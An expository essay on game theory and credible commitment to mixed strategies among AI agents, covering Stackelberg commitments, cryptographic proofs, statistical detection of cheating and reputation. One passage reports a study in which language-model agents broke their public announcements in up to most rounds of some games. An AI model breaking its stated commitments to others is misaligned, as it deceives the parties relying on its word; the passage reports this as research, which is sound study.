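# Credible commitment to mixed strategies among interacting AI agents

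## Random choice, commitment and proof: the background

In game theory, a mixed strategy is a plan to choose among several actions at random, with set probabilities. For example, a software agent that buys parts for a factory might check each incoming delivery with probability one half. Suppose it announces this plan to the supplier's agent, which knows that checking costs money. If the announcement alone stops the supplier from cheating, the buyer can save money by secretly checking nothing, so the supplier's agent has good reason to question whether the buyer's agent will follow the plan.

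To remove the doubt, the buyer would have to make a mixed commitment, binding itself before the supplier moves to choose by the probabilities it has announced. Game theory explains when such a commitment is worth making, and cryptography provides some of the tools the other side would need to check it.

### Games, strategies and equilibrium

A game is a formal model of a situation in which each party's result depends on its own choice and on what the others do. The model lists the players, the actions open to each, and a payoff for each player in every possible outcome. A payoff is a number that reflects how much a player likes an outcome, and it need not be money. In *Game Theory*, Turocy and von Stengel (2003) count a player's attitude to risk, and even the embarrassment of getting caught, as part of the payoff.

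A pure strategy is one definite choice, such as "check this delivery", or, in a game with several moves, a complete plan for all of them. Nash (1951), in *Non-Cooperative Games*, defined a mixed strategy as a set of non-negative numbers, one for each pure strategy, that add up to 1. A pure strategy is the special case in which one of the numbers is 1 and the rest are 0.

When choices are random, players compare expected payoffs, which are averages weighted by probability. Suppose the supplier gains 10 from a short delivery if the buyer doesn't check it and loses 30 if the buyer does, while a full delivery brings 0 either way. If the buyer checks with probability *p*, a short delivery has an expected payoff of 10(1 − *p*) − 30*p*, or 10 − 40*p*. When *p* is one half, this is −10, so the supplier's best response (the action with the highest expected payoff given what the other player is doing)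 is to deliver in full. When *p* is one tenth, it is +6, and the best response is to deliver short. The two actions tie when *p* is one quarter, so the supplier's choice depends on whether it believes *p* is above or below that.

A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each player, such that no player can gain by changing only its own strategy. Nash proved that every game with finitely many players and actions has at least one, if players may randomise over their actions. He also showed that a player in equilibrium randomises only among actions that give it the same expected payoff, since it could otherwise gain by dropping the worse ones. A player who promises to randomise therefore has no positive reason, in equilibrium, to keep to the exact odds.

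### Matching pennies

Matching pennies is the standard example of a game that requires mixing. Two players, Even and Odd, each secretly turn a coin to heads or tails and then show it. Even wins a penny from Odd if the coins match, and Odd wins one from Even if they differ. Each cell lists Even's payoff first.

| | Odd shows heads | Odd shows tails |
|---|---|---|
| Even shows heads | +1, −1 | −1, +1 |
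| Even shows tails | −1, +1 | +1, −1 |

No pair of pure strategies is stable here, because the loser would rather have shown the other side. If Even shows heads with probability *p* and Odd knows *p*, Odd expects 2*p* − 1 from showing tails and 1 − 2*p* from showing heads, and picks the larger. Even therefore loses a penny every round by always showing heads, and an average of a fifth of a penny a round by showing heads 60% of the time. When *p* is one half, both of Odd's options are worth zero, so knowing *p* doesn't help Odd. The same argument applies to Odd, so in the only Nash equilibrium each player shows heads with probability one half.

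A player needs to be unpredictable as well as choose with the right frequencies. One who strictly alternates between heads and tails shows heads half the time but loses every round to anyone who spots the pattern. People who try to be random tend to switch too often. In the 1950s two researchers at Bell Laboratories, David Hagelbarger and Claude Shannon, built machines that exploited such habits. Hagelbarger's machine sorted the state of play into eight situations, according to whether it had won each of the last two rounds and whether it had changed its choice between them. For each situation it kept a running count of whether repeating or changing would have won. Shannon's simpler machine checked whether its opponent had done the same thing the last two times a situation arose. If so, it played as if the opponent would do it again. Otherwise, it played at random.

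Breazu, Volovici and colleagues (2020), in *On Hagelbarger's and Shannon's matching pennies playing machines*, rebuilt both machines in software and played them against each other. Over ten games of 200 rounds, Shannon's design won an average of about 113 rounds per game. A third program, which searched the whole history of play for repeated patterns, beat both older designs by a similar margin. The differences are modest and the sample is small, but the programs needed very little memory to exploit their opponents. Against fair, independent coin flips, none of them could do better than break even in the long run.

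### Commitment

Randomness protects a player who wants to stay unpredictable, while commitment deliberately makes a player predictable. A player commits by removing some of its own later options, or attaching a penalty to them, in a way the other side can see.

Schelling (1956), in *An Essay on Bargaining*, describes a buyer who values a house at $20,000 and wants to pay $16,000. If he only says he will pay no more, the seller need not believe him, because both know he would still gain by paying $19,000. So he makes an enforceable bet with a third party, agreeing to forfeit $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. Buying at $19,000 would then cost him $24,000 in total, more than the house is worth to him, so he is better off refusing. A seller who sees the bet can accept $16,000 or lose the sale.

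The buyer gains by giving something up, which is the paradox that interested Schelling. The device fails if the seller never learns of the bet, or can pay the third party a modest sum to release the buyer. If the seller has meanwhile bound himself to accept no less than $19,000, there is no sale.

Commitment can help both sides too. Turocy and von Stengel describe an internet provider that chooses between high and low quality while a customer decides whether to buy. When they choose at the same time, low quality gives the provider a higher payoff whatever the customer does. The customer foresees this and doesn't buy, and each gets a payoff of 1. If the provider instead fixes its quality first and the customer can see it, the provider picks high quality, the customer buys, and each gets 2. Here the provider is the leader, who commits first, and the customer is the follower, who sees the commitment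 and responds. In a Stackelberg equilibrium, the leader makes its best commitment and the follower best-responds to it. A leader can also commit to probabilities over its actions, and in some games it gains more that way than by committing to a single action.

An announcement alone provides neither commitment nor proof. In *When Agents Lie*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had groups of five language-model agents play six games for ten rounds each. In every round, each agent wrote a private plan, made a non-binding public announcement, and then acted. When all five agents ran on the same model, how often they broke their word depended heavily on the game. Agents running on Claude Opus 4.6 never did so in a game where the group's reward equals the lowest effort anyone makes, but did so 61.9% of the time in one where somebody has to volunteer and accept a lower reward. For Llama 4 Maverick,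 the rate ranged from 10.2% to 98.6% across games. Some breaches were benign. In a game about splitting a restaurant bill, the Llama agents announced the expensive dish but ordered the cheap one, which left the whole group better off. Newer models may behave differently, but an agent that cannot tell which of these situations it is in should put little weight on what others announce.

The speaker's promise therefore needs outside enforcement. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2025) studies commitments whose breach other players or an outside observer can detect from the play itself. Courts or the fear of losing a reputation can enforce such promises, and Sauerberg and Oesterheld think that detectability is close to necessary for any outside enforcement. Random choice makes detection harder, because a single observed action is consistent with many different probabilities.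 *Beyond Symmetry in Repeated Games with Restarts* (2025) leaves for future work the problem of an opponent who plays the permitted actions with the wrong probabilities, but suggests that cryptographic protocols like those Manuel Blum published in 1983 might solve it.

### The cryptographic tools

Four tools matter most for what follows.

A **hash function** turns data of any length into a short string of fixed length, called the digest. The same data always gives the same digest. With a good hash function, nobody knows a practical way to find two inputs with the same digest, or to recover a hard-to-guess input from its digest. An agent can therefore publish the digest of a secret number and reveal the number later, and anyone can confirm that it is the same number.

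A **digital signature** ties a message to the holder of a secret key. Only that key can produce the signature, and anyone with the matching public key can check it. The signature proves who signed the message and that the message has not changed since, but it does not prove that the message is true.

A **zero-knowledge proof** shows a verifier that a statement is true without revealing anything else. The buyer's agent could publish a digest of a secret number that determines its schedule of checks under an agreed rule. It could then use a zero-knowledge proof to show that the schedule has at least ten checks this month without revealing the dates.

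A **smart contract** is a program on a blockchain, a ledger that many computers maintain together. It can hold money, and it runs as written without further consent from the parties. The buyer could lock a deposit in a smart contract that sends it to the supplier if the buyer fails to reveal its number on time, which is Schelling's bet with a program in place of the third party.

Most of these guarantees assume limited computing power, so breaking them is impractical rather than strictly impossible. *Pseudo-Equilibria* (2025) analyzes a game in which one player commits cryptographically to a random string and the other tries to guess it. If the commitment scheme is ideal, it is a Nash equilibrium for both players to choose uniformly at random. If the scheme is real, the guesser can also try to break it by brute force, and even a tiny chance of success can be enough to rule out a strict equilibrium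 of this kind. A well-chosen scheme is still secure enough in practice, and the paper proposes a looser notion of equilibrium under which the original analysis holds.

### What is different about AI agents

People can use all of these tools, and companies do so daily. AI agents differ from people in two ways that affect commitment. First, they can use cryptography directly. A software agent can draw a number, hash it, sign the digest and check the other side's proof as ordinary steps in a negotiation. These steps take so little computation that they are practical even for a single delivery.

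The other difference is that source code determines what an AI agent does, so another party can sometimes predict its behaviour reliably by reading the code or running a copy in advance (Kovařík, Hammond and colleagues, 2024, *Game Theory with Simulation in the Presence of Unpredictable Randomisation*). No human negotiator can offer that kind of access. *An Economy of AI Agents* (2025) puts the ability to respond to each other's source code first among the ways AI agents might differ strategically from humans.

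The effect on a game can be large. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, yet both would be better off cooperating. *Math for AI safety* (2026) describes a program, CliqueBot, that cooperates if and only if its opponent's code matches its own byte for byte. Two copies therefore cooperate. If one player submits a program that defects instead, the other player's CliqueBot also defects, so the first player gains nothing by switching. The two CliqueBots form a program equilibrium, in which neither player can raise its expected payoff by submitting different code. Researchers have begun to test language models in such settings. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (2025), the models write the programs and exchange them before play.

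CliqueBot is one line of logic, however, whereas a modern AI model's behaviour comes from billions of numerical weights that no person wrote. Whoever holds a copy can run it without understanding it. Leskelä argues in *Commitment ability in multipolar AI scenarios* that such systems could remain about as opaque to each other as human brains are. She notes that researchers have mapped the 302 neurons of the roundworm *C. elegans* and still mostly cannot explain how they work together. Inspecting an agent could also miss something it had arranged in its surroundings beforehand. Transparency is better thought of as an option that some AI agents will have, and that will take effort to use, than as something that comes with being software.

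### The odds, the draw and the act

An agent's code need not determine everything the agent does, because the code can use random numbers that nobody else can predict. Kovařík and colleagues illustrate this with a robot that plays rock-paper-scissors by choosing each action with probability one third. An opponent gains nothing from knowing these probabilities, but wins every time if they learn the robot's next action in advance.

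For the buyer's agent, the **odds** are the announced probability of one half. The **draw** is the random number for Tuesday's delivery and the instruction it yields, "check" or "do not check". The **act** is opening the crate on Tuesday or leaving it shut. The buyer can bind itself to any of these without binding itself to the others. If it fixes only the odds, it can keep drawing until it gets "do not check" and present that as its only draw. If it fixes the odds and the draw but not the act, it can still ignore an instruction to check.

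Timing also matters, since the supplier should know the odds before it ships but must not know the draw until afterwards. *Sender-Receiver Games with Payment Commitments* (2026) models this arrangement formally. One player publicly commits to a lottery over payment schemes, the other sees the lottery but not its result, and enforcement follows once the result has been verified. The payments in that model are part of the contract, so enforcing the contract carries them out. A smart contract can likewise pay out money it already holds, but it cannot open a crate. The supplier needs a camera, a broken seal or a witness it trusts to find out whether the buyer opened it.

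## What a mixed commitment is worth to the one who makes it

Suppose for now that the problem of proof is solved, so the follower sees and believes the leader's odds, and the leader acts on whatever it draws. Game theory can then put a value on the commitment. *On Stackelberg Mixed Strategies* (Conitzer, 2016) does this with a small game, a standard example in the field. Each cell lists the leader's payoff first.

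| | Follower plays L | Follower plays R |
|---|---|---|
| Leader plays U | 1, 1 | 3, 0 |
| Leader plays D | 0, 0 | 2, 1 |

U gives the leader 1 more than D whatever the follower does. If the two choose at the same time, the follower can infer that the leader will play U, so it plays L, and each gets 1. If the leader can commit to D before the follower moves, the follower prefers R, which gives it 1 instead of 0, and the leader gets 2.

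Committing to a mixture is better still. Let *p* be the probability of U. The follower expects *p* from L and 1 − *p* from R, so it plays R as long as *p* is below one half. The leader then expects 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 2 + *p*, which is 2.49 when *p* is 0.49 and approaches 2.5 as *p* approaches one half. Beyond one half, the follower switches to L and the leader gets at most 1. The leader plays D only to keep the follower on R, and half the time is enough, so it can play U and collect 3 the rest of the time.

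This works only if the follower learns the probabilities but not the action drawn. Suppose the leader tossed a coin in public and then committed to the result. After U the follower would play L, after D it would play R, and the leader would average 1.5, less than it gets by committing to D outright. Conitzer points out that no lottery over visible commitments can beat the best single one, since an average cannot exceed its largest term. Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2024) explain in *Computing Optimal Commitments to Strategies and Outcome-Conditional Utility Transfers* that randomising helps when followers can observe the leader's long-run frequencies but not its action this time.

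### Ties and safety margins

At exactly one half, the follower is indifferent between L and R. Game theorists usually assume that the follower breaks the tie in the leader's favour, and they call the result a strong Stackelberg equilibrium. *Pure or Unstable* (2026) defines the "highest leader payoff" as the leader's payoff in this equilibrium, which is 2.5 in this game. Without the assumption, the leader would have no best commitment, because 0.499 is better than 0.49, 0.4999 is better than 0.499, and so on.

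The assumption is harmless here, because a leader that sets *p* at 0.499 gives up a thousandth of a point and makes R strictly better for the follower. This adjustment fails only in games where the action the leader wants from the follower is never the follower's single best response, whatever odds the leader sets. In those games, the leader depends on the follower to break ties in its favor.

The leader's best odds, however, leave no margin for error. If the follower mistakenly thinks *p* is slightly above one half, it plays L, and the leader's payoff falls from 2.5 to 0.5. If the follower estimates *p* from past behaviour and may be off by 0.05, the leader should therefore keep *p* at or below 0.45 and accept a payoff of at most 2.45. If the follower could check the odds exactly, the leader could set *p* much closer to one half.

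### Computing the best commitment

In larger games, the leader needs a systematic way to find the best odds. Conitzer and Tuomas Sandholm published one in 2006 that uses linear programs, which computers can solve efficiently. A linear program maximises a weighted sum of unknowns, subject to limits on other weighted sums of those unknowns.

The method takes each follower action *t* in turn and looks for the odds that serve the leader best among those that make *t* a best response. Write *p*(*s*) for the probability of the leader's action *s*, and *u*₁ and *u*₂ for the payoffs of leader and follower. The program for *t* is:

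- maximise Σ *p*(*s*) *u*₁(*s*, *t*), summing over the leader's actions *s*;
- subject to Σ *p*(*s*) [*u*₂(*s*, *t*) − *u*₂(*s*, *t*′)] ≥ 0 for every other follower action *t*′;
- with every *p*(*s*) at least 0, and all of them adding up to 1.

The middle line ensures that *t* is a best response for the follower. If no odds make it one, the program for *t* has no solution and the leader skips it. In Conitzer's game, the program for L maximises *p*(U) subject to *p*(U) ≥ *p*(D), which gives 1. The program for R maximises 3*p*(U) + 2*p*(D) subject to *p*(D) ≥ *p*(U), which gives 2.5 at even odds. Since 2.5 is larger, the leader commits to even odds.

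Trying every mixture on a grid would be impractical by comparison, since ten actions with probabilities in steps of one hundredth give more than four trillion mixtures. Conitzer also notes that nobody knew a comparably fast general method for finding a Nash equilibrium, even with two players.

Conitzer and Korzhyk's *Commitment to Correlated Strategies* (2011) merged the separate programs into one, whose unknowns are the probabilities *p*(*s*, *t*) of each pair of actions. The merged program maximises the leader's expected payoff, subject to Σ *p*(*s*, *t*) [*u*₂(*s*, *t*) − *u*₂(*s*, *t*′)] ≥ 0 for every *t* and each alternative *t*′.

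The merged program also describes a new kind of commitment, which Conitzer and Korzhyk call committing to a correlated strategy. The leader promises to draw a pair (*s*, *t*) with the stated probabilities, play *s* itself and recommend *t* to the follower. The constraints ensure that the follower does best by playing *t*, given what the recommendation implies about *s*.

With only one follower, the leader gains nothing by varying its recommendation. Suppose it sometimes recommends L and sometimes R. One of these gives the leader an average payoff at least as high as the other does. The leader can make that recommendation every time, keeping the probabilities it used for its own actions alongside that recommendation. The follower faces the same odds as before, so it still complies. A recommendation that never changes carries no information, so the scheme is equivalent to an ordinary mixed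 commitment.

Conitzer and Korzhyk timed both approaches on random games with 50 actions per player, and the merged program was usually much faster. Preliminary tests suggested that it scales less well to larger games.

### Why the leader does at least as well as in equilibrium

Committing to a pure strategy can hurt a player. In rock-paper-scissors, for example, a player who commits to rock will lose to paper. For mixed commitments in two-player games, von Stengel and Zamir (2004) proved in *Leadership with commitment to mixed strategies* that the leader, the player who commits, does at least as well as in any Nash equilibrium of the simultaneous game, and at least as well as in any correlated equilibrium. In a correlated equilibrium, a mediator draws a pair of actions and tells each player only its own action, and each player wants to follow its instruction.

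If the leader commits to its strategy from the Nash equilibrium it likes best, every action the follower might have played in that equilibrium is still a best response. The leader's equilibrium payoff is an average of its payoffs from those actions, so it gets at least that much if the follower picks the action that is best for the leader.

Conitzer and Korzhyk's program gives an equally short proof for correlated equilibria. To find the correlated equilibrium that is best for the leader, one adds constraints to the program to ensure that the leader also wants to follow its instructions. A committed leader doesn't need these constraints, and removing them can't lower the maximum, so the leader does at least as well by committing as in any correlated equilibrium.

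Both arguments assume that the follower breaks ties in the leader's favor. Von Stengel and Zamir also considered the case where the follower may not. The leader's possible payoffs then form an interval, which in most games is a single number, and the interval as a whole is still at least as good as the range of equilibrium payoffs.

*On the commitment value and commitment optimal strategies in bimatrix games* (2016) shows that, in two-player games without certain coincidences among the payoffs, if the leader's best commitment is a single action, that action and the follower's reply form a Nash equilibrium. If the leader had a better action against that reply, it could gain by shifting a little probability to that action without changing the follower's reply. So if the leader's best commitment gives it more than every Nash equilibrium does, that commitment must be mixed. In Conitzer's game,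 committing to D gives the leader more than the equilibrium payoff of 1, so D cannot be the best commitment.

Commitment and randomization are also linked in communication. *Commitment and Randomization in Communication* (2024) studies a sender who can commit in advance to how it will report what it knows. Its results imply that a school that gains from committing to a grading policy must also prefer to grade unfairly. But commitment has no value for at least a quarter of all possible preferences when the receiver has two actions to choose from, and for at least one in 27 when the receiver has three.

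Often a leader can make only part of its behaviour visible. Conitzer modelled this in *Computing Equilibria with Partial Commitment* (2016) by sorting the leader's actions into groups that the follower can tell apart. The leader cannot commit at all if there is only one group, and can commit fully if every action has its own group. In randomly generated games, moving from one group to two produced most of the gain from commitment. A buyer may therefore get much of the benefit even if its supplier can verify only how often the buyer opens crates, and not how closely it looks inside. Payoffs in real dealings are not random, so this result is encouraging but not conclusive.

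### Three or more players

The guarantee fails once the leader faces two or more followers whose actions also affect each other. After the commitment, the followers still play a game among themselves, which may have several equilibria. If the leader commits to its part of a Nash equilibrium, the followers can still play theirs, but they may settle on another equilibrium that is worse for the leader. Computing which of the followers' equilibria is best for the leader is also intractable in general. An ordinary mixed commitment includes no recommendations to the followers, so it cannot coordinate them as a mediator could. In *Leadership games with convex strategy sets*, von Stengel and Zamir (2010) report that most of their two-player conclusions do not hold with more than one follower.

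Conitzer and Korzhyk illustrate the value of recommendations with a game between the manager of a wildlife refuge, a lion and a photographer. The manager goes to one of two open places, A or B. The lion goes to A, B or a hiding place, and the photographer goes to A or B or stays at home. The manager gets 2 for meeting the lion, 1 if the lion is at the other open place, and 0 if it hides. The lion gets 0 if it meets a human and 1 otherwise. The photographer gets 2 for meeting the lion, 1 for staying at home, and 0 for going out and missing the lion.

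Without any commitment, the manager gets nothing. The lion can always secure 1 by hiding, so it comes out only if it is sure to be alone. It can't be sure of that, because the manager would go wherever it expected the lion to be. If the manager mixes between A and B and says nothing more, both places are risky and the lion hides. Committing to A for certain is a little better. The lion can then visit B safely as long as the photographer stays at home, but the photographer will stay at home only if the lion is at B no more than half the time. The manager therefore gets at most 0.5.

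With a correlated commitment, the manager gets 1. The manager picks A or B by coin toss, sends the lion to the other place, and tells the photographer to stay at home. The lion is safe. The photographer knows that the lion is out but not where, so a trip would yield 1 on average, no more than staying at home. The scheme depends on revealing the result of the toss to the lion while hiding it from the photographer.

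The merged linear program extends to any number of players, so the best correlated commitment remains easy to compute even when the best ordinary commitment is not. But the leader needs a private channel to each follower, and each follower must trust that its recommendation came from the announced lottery.

### When the leader gains nothing, and when the follower loses

In a two-player zero-sum game, where one side's gain is the other's loss, the best mixed commitment is worth the same as equilibrium play. This follows from John von Neumann's minimax theorem of 1928. The most a player can guarantee itself when the opponent knows its mixture equals the least the opponent can hold it to. In matching pennies, for example, a player who mixes evenly has the same expected payoff whether or not it announces the odds. *Deterministic Stackelberg Strategies in Robotaxi Assignment Games* (2026) applies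 the theorem to two firms with directly opposed interests. A firm can find its best mixed commitment with one linear program, and the same mixture is its strategy in a Nash equilibrium. An inspector, by contrast, can gain by announcing its odds, because its interests are not the exact opposite of the inspected party's.

When the leader does gain from a mixed commitment, the follower may lose. In Conitzer's game, the follower gets 1 if the leader makes no commitment or commits to D, but only 0.5 if the leader commits to even odds. The two players' payoffs add up to 3 under either commitment, so moving from D to the mixture shifts half a point from the follower to the leader. A follower with any say would therefore prefer a leader that can prove its action to one that can prove only its odds.

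The loss can be larger when the leader can promise payments too. Sauerberg and Oesterheld give an example, here with one choice of numbers:

| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | −1, 0 | −1, −100 | −1, 0 |
| Bottom | 2, 0 | 0, 2 | 0, 1 |

Without commitments or payments, the players end at Bottom and Middle, where the leader gets 0 and the follower gets 2. Suppose the leader instead commits to playing Top with probability 1 in 101 and promises to pay the follower 1 whenever the outcome is Bottom and Left. The follower now has a small risk of losing 100 if it plays Middle, which lowers the value of Middle to about 0.99. The promised payment raises the value of Left to the same figure, which Right already has. If the follower breaks the tie in the leader's favour, the leader gets about 0.98 and the follower loses about half its original payoff. The leader needs both the commitment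 and the payment. Without the payment, Left cannot beat Right. Without the risk, the leader would have to pay 2 to move the follower from Middle, which would use up the leader's whole gain.

A leader and a follower can also both gain at a third party's expense. *Commitment in first-price auctions*, by Xu and Ligett, studies auctions in which all the bidders know each other's values for the item and one of them announces a mixed strategy before the others bid. If this leader values the item more than all the other bidders except the one who values it most, the best commitment benefits the leader and that rival equally. Their gain comes out of the seller's revenue, because the ordinary auction already gives the item to whoever values it most.

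### Committing to a set of mixtures

A leader can also commit to a set of mixtures without saying which one it will use. Collina, Derr and Roth (2024) study this case in *The Value of Ambiguous Commitments in Multi-Follower Games*. They assume that followers are ambiguity-averse, meaning that each judges a response by its worst expected payoff over the set. They also judge the leader's payoff by its worst case, so the leader cannot gain by picking its favourite mixture afterwards.

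A leader facing a single follower who can also randomise gains nothing by announcing a set of possible mixtures instead of one. Any such set contains at least one mixture to which the follower's cautious response is also an ordinary best response, so the leader could announce that mixture alone and do no worse.

The result is very different with two followers. Suppose the leader chooses A or B once, and the choice applies to both followers. Each follower can take a safe payoff of 1 or gamble. Follower 1's gamble yields 100 if the leader plays A and 0 otherwise, while follower 2's yields 100 if the leader plays B and 0 otherwise. The leader loses whatever the followers win. If it announces even odds, both gamble, each expects 50, and the leader loses 100. No other odds reduce the loss, since discouraging one gamble makes the other more attractive. If the leader announces only that it will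 play A or B, without giving odds, each cautious follower fears getting 0 and takes the safe 1, so the leader loses only 2. The advantage of withholding the odds grows without limit as the prize increases.

In this example the leader could do equally well by making a separate commitment to each follower, and Collina and colleagues prove that in zero-sum games a joint vague commitment never beats separate precise ones. It can do so in other games. One such game has the same follower payoffs, but the leader earns 1 from follower 1 when the leader plays A and follower 1 plays safe, and 1 from follower 2 when the leader plays B and follower 2 plays safe. With separate commitments, the leader can keep follower 1 from gambling only by playing A at most 1% of the time, so it earns at most 0.01 from follower 1. The same holds for follower 2 and action B, for a total of at most 0.02. With a joint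 vague commitment both followers play safe, and the leader earns 1 whichever action it takes.

Collina and colleagues suggest airport security as an application. A precise policy has to make checks for every type of threat reasonably likely, which is expensive. With a vague policy, the airport could run a single type of check each day and still deter cautious attackers of every type.

The scheme depends heavily on that caution, because a follower 1 that treats A and B as equally likely expects 50 from its gamble and takes it. The evidence for ambiguity aversion that Collina and colleagues cite comes from experiments on people, and a software agent built to maximise expected payoff would not share the trait. Their scheme also needs a third party that picks unpredictably from the set but that everyone trusts to stay within it.

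### A separate idea, or an equilibrium of a larger game?

Some game theorists would say that commitment changes the game being played but needs no new solution concept. They would model it as a larger game in which the leader first chooses a mixture and the follower moves after seeing it. The Stackelberg outcome is then a subgame perfect equilibrium, which means that the players' strategies form an equilibrium from every point in the game onwards, including points they never reach.

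Conitzer accepts that this description is correct but thinks it hides too much. The leader's first move has infinitely many options, so nobody can write out the larger game in full, and the description doesn't reveal that a few linear programs would solve it. It also obscures the link to the minimax theorem. Comparing the leader's payoff with its Nash payoff then means comparing two different games, when the natural comparison is between two ways of playing the same game. He adds that correlated equilibrium can also be described as a Nash equilibrium of a larger game, one with private signals added, yet theorists routinely study it in its own right.

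He grants that the larger game may better justify expecting reasoning players to behave this way. The larger game also makes the main assumption explicit, since its rules let the leader commit to even odds and guarantee that the follower sees the commitment. Outside the model, the leader has to find a way to make that commitment and show the follower that it has done so.

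## Why a promise to randomise is hard to believe

Suppose the leader in Conitzer's game announces that it will toss a fair coin in private and play U on heads and D on tails. It offers no proof, and the two players will meet only once. The follower has a strong argument for ignoring the announcement:

1. Any single action by the leader is consistent with almost any odds it could have announced.
2. When the coin says D, the leader gains by playing U instead.
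3. The follower knows the leader's payoffs, so it can foresee this.
4. The follower should therefore expect U whatever the leader announces, and play L.

If the follower reasons this way, each player gets 1, the same as if the leader had made no promise. The leader would get 2.5 if it could make the follower believe the promise.

### How well the premises hold

Suppose a leader promises to choose between U and D by flipping a fair coin. An honest leader plays U half the time, and a leader that ignores its coin plays U every time. If a follower initially thinks the two equally likely, then after seeing one U it should put the chance of dishonesty at two thirds, which is grounds for suspicion but not proof of a breach. By contrast, a leader that promised to play D and then played U has plainly broken its word.

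The second premise holds in this game because the leader's payoff is 1 higher from U than from D, whatever the follower does. Conitzer notes that a bare promise to play D therefore fails, since the leader would always back out. If the leader instead promises to play U and D with equal probability, it has a reason to back out only when the draw selects D, but nobody else can see when that happens.

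Other games, such as matching pennies, don't create this temptation. In equilibrium, heads and tails are worth the same to Even, so it has no reason either to override its coin or to toss it. Only the danger that Odd will notice and exploit a bias keeps Even playing heads about half the time. Even randomises to protect itself and doesn't need Odd to believe a promise, whereas the leader in Conitzer's game gains only if the follower believes its promise.

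Some useful commitments are self-protecting. In a security game, a defender assigns guards to targets and an attacker picks one target to attack. *Stackelberg vs. Nash in Security Games* (2014) shows that the defender's best commitment in this game is also a Nash equilibrium strategy if a guard who can cover a set of targets can also cover any part of that set. In experiments, this was usually true even without that condition. When it is true, the defender can use the same odds whether or not the attacker believes them.

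Under the third premise, the follower is certain the leader will cheat when cheating benefits it. Suppose instead the follower thinks the leader keeps its word with probability *q* and otherwise plays U. If the leader promises D with probability *d*, the follower expects D with probability *qd* and plays R only if *qd* is at least one half. A promise of even odds then works only if *q* is 1. If *q* is 0.9, the leader has to promise D at least 56% of the time, and an honest leader gets about 2.44. If *q* is below one half, no promise works. A leader with a good reputation can therefore overcome a little doubt by promising D slightly more than half the time, but a leader the follower doesn't know may be unable to make any promise that works.

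### Learning the odds by watching

The usual reply is that if the leader plays many times, followers can count how often it takes each action. Large departures from the promised probabilities show up quickly, since a fair coin has only a 1 in 1,024 chance of landing heads ten times in a row. Followers need far more rounds to detect small departures.

Suppose the leader promises to play D half the time but plays it only 45% of the time. The follower counts the Ds over *n* rounds and raises an alarm if there are too few. It wants to accuse an honest leader no more than 5% of the time and to catch this particular cheat 80% of the time. With the usual normal approximation, these two requirements give

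√*n* = [1.645 × √(0.5 × 0.5) + 0.842 × √(0.45 × 0.55)] ÷ (0.5 − 0.45) ≈ 24.8,

so *n* is about 616. The figures 1.645 and 0.842 are the numbers of standard deviations that correspond to the 5% and the 80%. A buyer that receives one delivery a week would need almost twelve years to build up such a record, while software agents that trade every minute would need about ten hours.

The leader gains 1 each time it plays U instead of D. The table shows how many rounds the follower needs to detect different degrees of cheating, and what the leader gains in the meantime if the follower keeps playing R.

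| True share of D | Rounds needed | Leader's total gain |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | about 150 | 15 |
| 45% | about 616 | 31 |
| 49% | about 15,500 | 155 |

A test of this kind needs about four times as many rounds to detect a deviation half as large, so the leader that cheats least per round gains the most in total before it is likely to be caught.

A frequency count also doesn't show whether the moves are random. A leader that strictly alternates plays D exactly 308 times in 616 rounds and never sets off the alarm. But a follower that spots the pattern plays R when D is due and L when U is due. The follower then gets 1 every round instead of an average of 0.5, and the leader's average falls from 2.5 to 1.5. A leader can also choose when to play each move to suit itself. For example, a buyer's agent that promised to check half of all deliveries could pick the crates that are easiest to open and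 still check the promised number.

The follower can look for patterns as well as totals. A fair coin repeats its last result about half the time, so the follower can detect strict alternation within a dozen rounds. More elaborate patterns are harder to find. A sequence computed from a secret starting number can pass all the standard statistical tests, even though the agent that generated it knows every term in advance. Passing the tests therefore doesn't prove that a sequence has no pattern.

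Judging a leader by its past plays can also hurt a leader that keeps its promise. Muthukumar and Sahai (2019), in *Robust Commitments and Partial Reputation*, study a leader that keeps to its odds and a follower that responds to the frequencies in *N* past plays. If the leader's best odds are exactly at the threshold where the follower would switch responses, random variation puts the follower's estimate on the wrong side about half the time. More observations don't fix this, because they bring the estimate closer to the threshold but it still falls on either side. In Conitzer's game, a leader that mixes evenly would average only about 1.6 against a follower that has seen 100 plays, and about 1.5 against one that has seen many thousands.

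The remedy is again a safety margin. With 100 observed plays, a leader that plays U 39% of the time averages about 2.37. Muthukumar and Sahai show how to choose such a margin in larger games, and in their simulations of random security games the remaining loss shrank roughly in proportion to 1/√*N*. They also prove that a leader can gain little from the follower's misjudgements once *N* is large. But their follower assumes that the leader sticks to some fixed odds, so the result covers how well the follower can see those odds and doesn't explain why the leader would keep to them.

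### Reputation

A leader may keep to its odds because it would lose future business by abandoning them. Economists model this with a long-lived leader that meets a new follower each round, and each follower knows the history of play. The followers think the leader is probably an ordinary player that maximises its own payoff. But they assign some probability, perhaps very small, to the leader being a "commitment type" that always plays the same odds.

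*Maintaining a Reputation when Strategies are Imperfectly Observed* (Fudenberg and Levine, 1992) showed that a sufficiently patient leader in such a game gets close to the payoff it could get by committing publicly. *Reputation Effects* (Mailath, 2007) illustrates the result with a firm that chooses high or low effort while customers choose an expensive or a cheap product. The firm has the same payoffs as Conitzer's leader, and the customers have the same best responses as the follower. If customers think the firm might be a type that always chooses high effort, a patient firm can count on a payoff of almost 2. If they also think it might be a type that mixes high and low effort at close to even odds, it can count on almost 2.5.

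The proof rests on imitation. An ordinary leader can always play the commitment type's odds. Either the followers already expect roughly those odds and respond accordingly, or they expect something else, in which case the leader's actions gradually shift their beliefs towards the commitment type. The followers can't be surprised indefinitely. For any small number η there is a number *K* such that, with probability at least 1 − η, they respond wrongly in no more than *K* rounds. If *v* is the leader's payoff from commitment and *m* is the lowest payoff in the game, the leader's average payoff is at least

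(1 − η)δ^*K* *v* + [1 − (1 − η)δ^*K*] *m*.

The discount factor δ is the weight the leader gives to a payoff in the next round relative to one now. *K* does not depend on δ, so the early losses matter little to a patient leader. With *v* = 2.49, *m* = 0, η = 0.01 and, for illustration, *K* = 100, the guarantee is 2.44 when δ is 0.9999 and 2.23 when δ is 0.999. It falls to 0.90 when δ is 0.99, which is less than the leader would get with no reputation.

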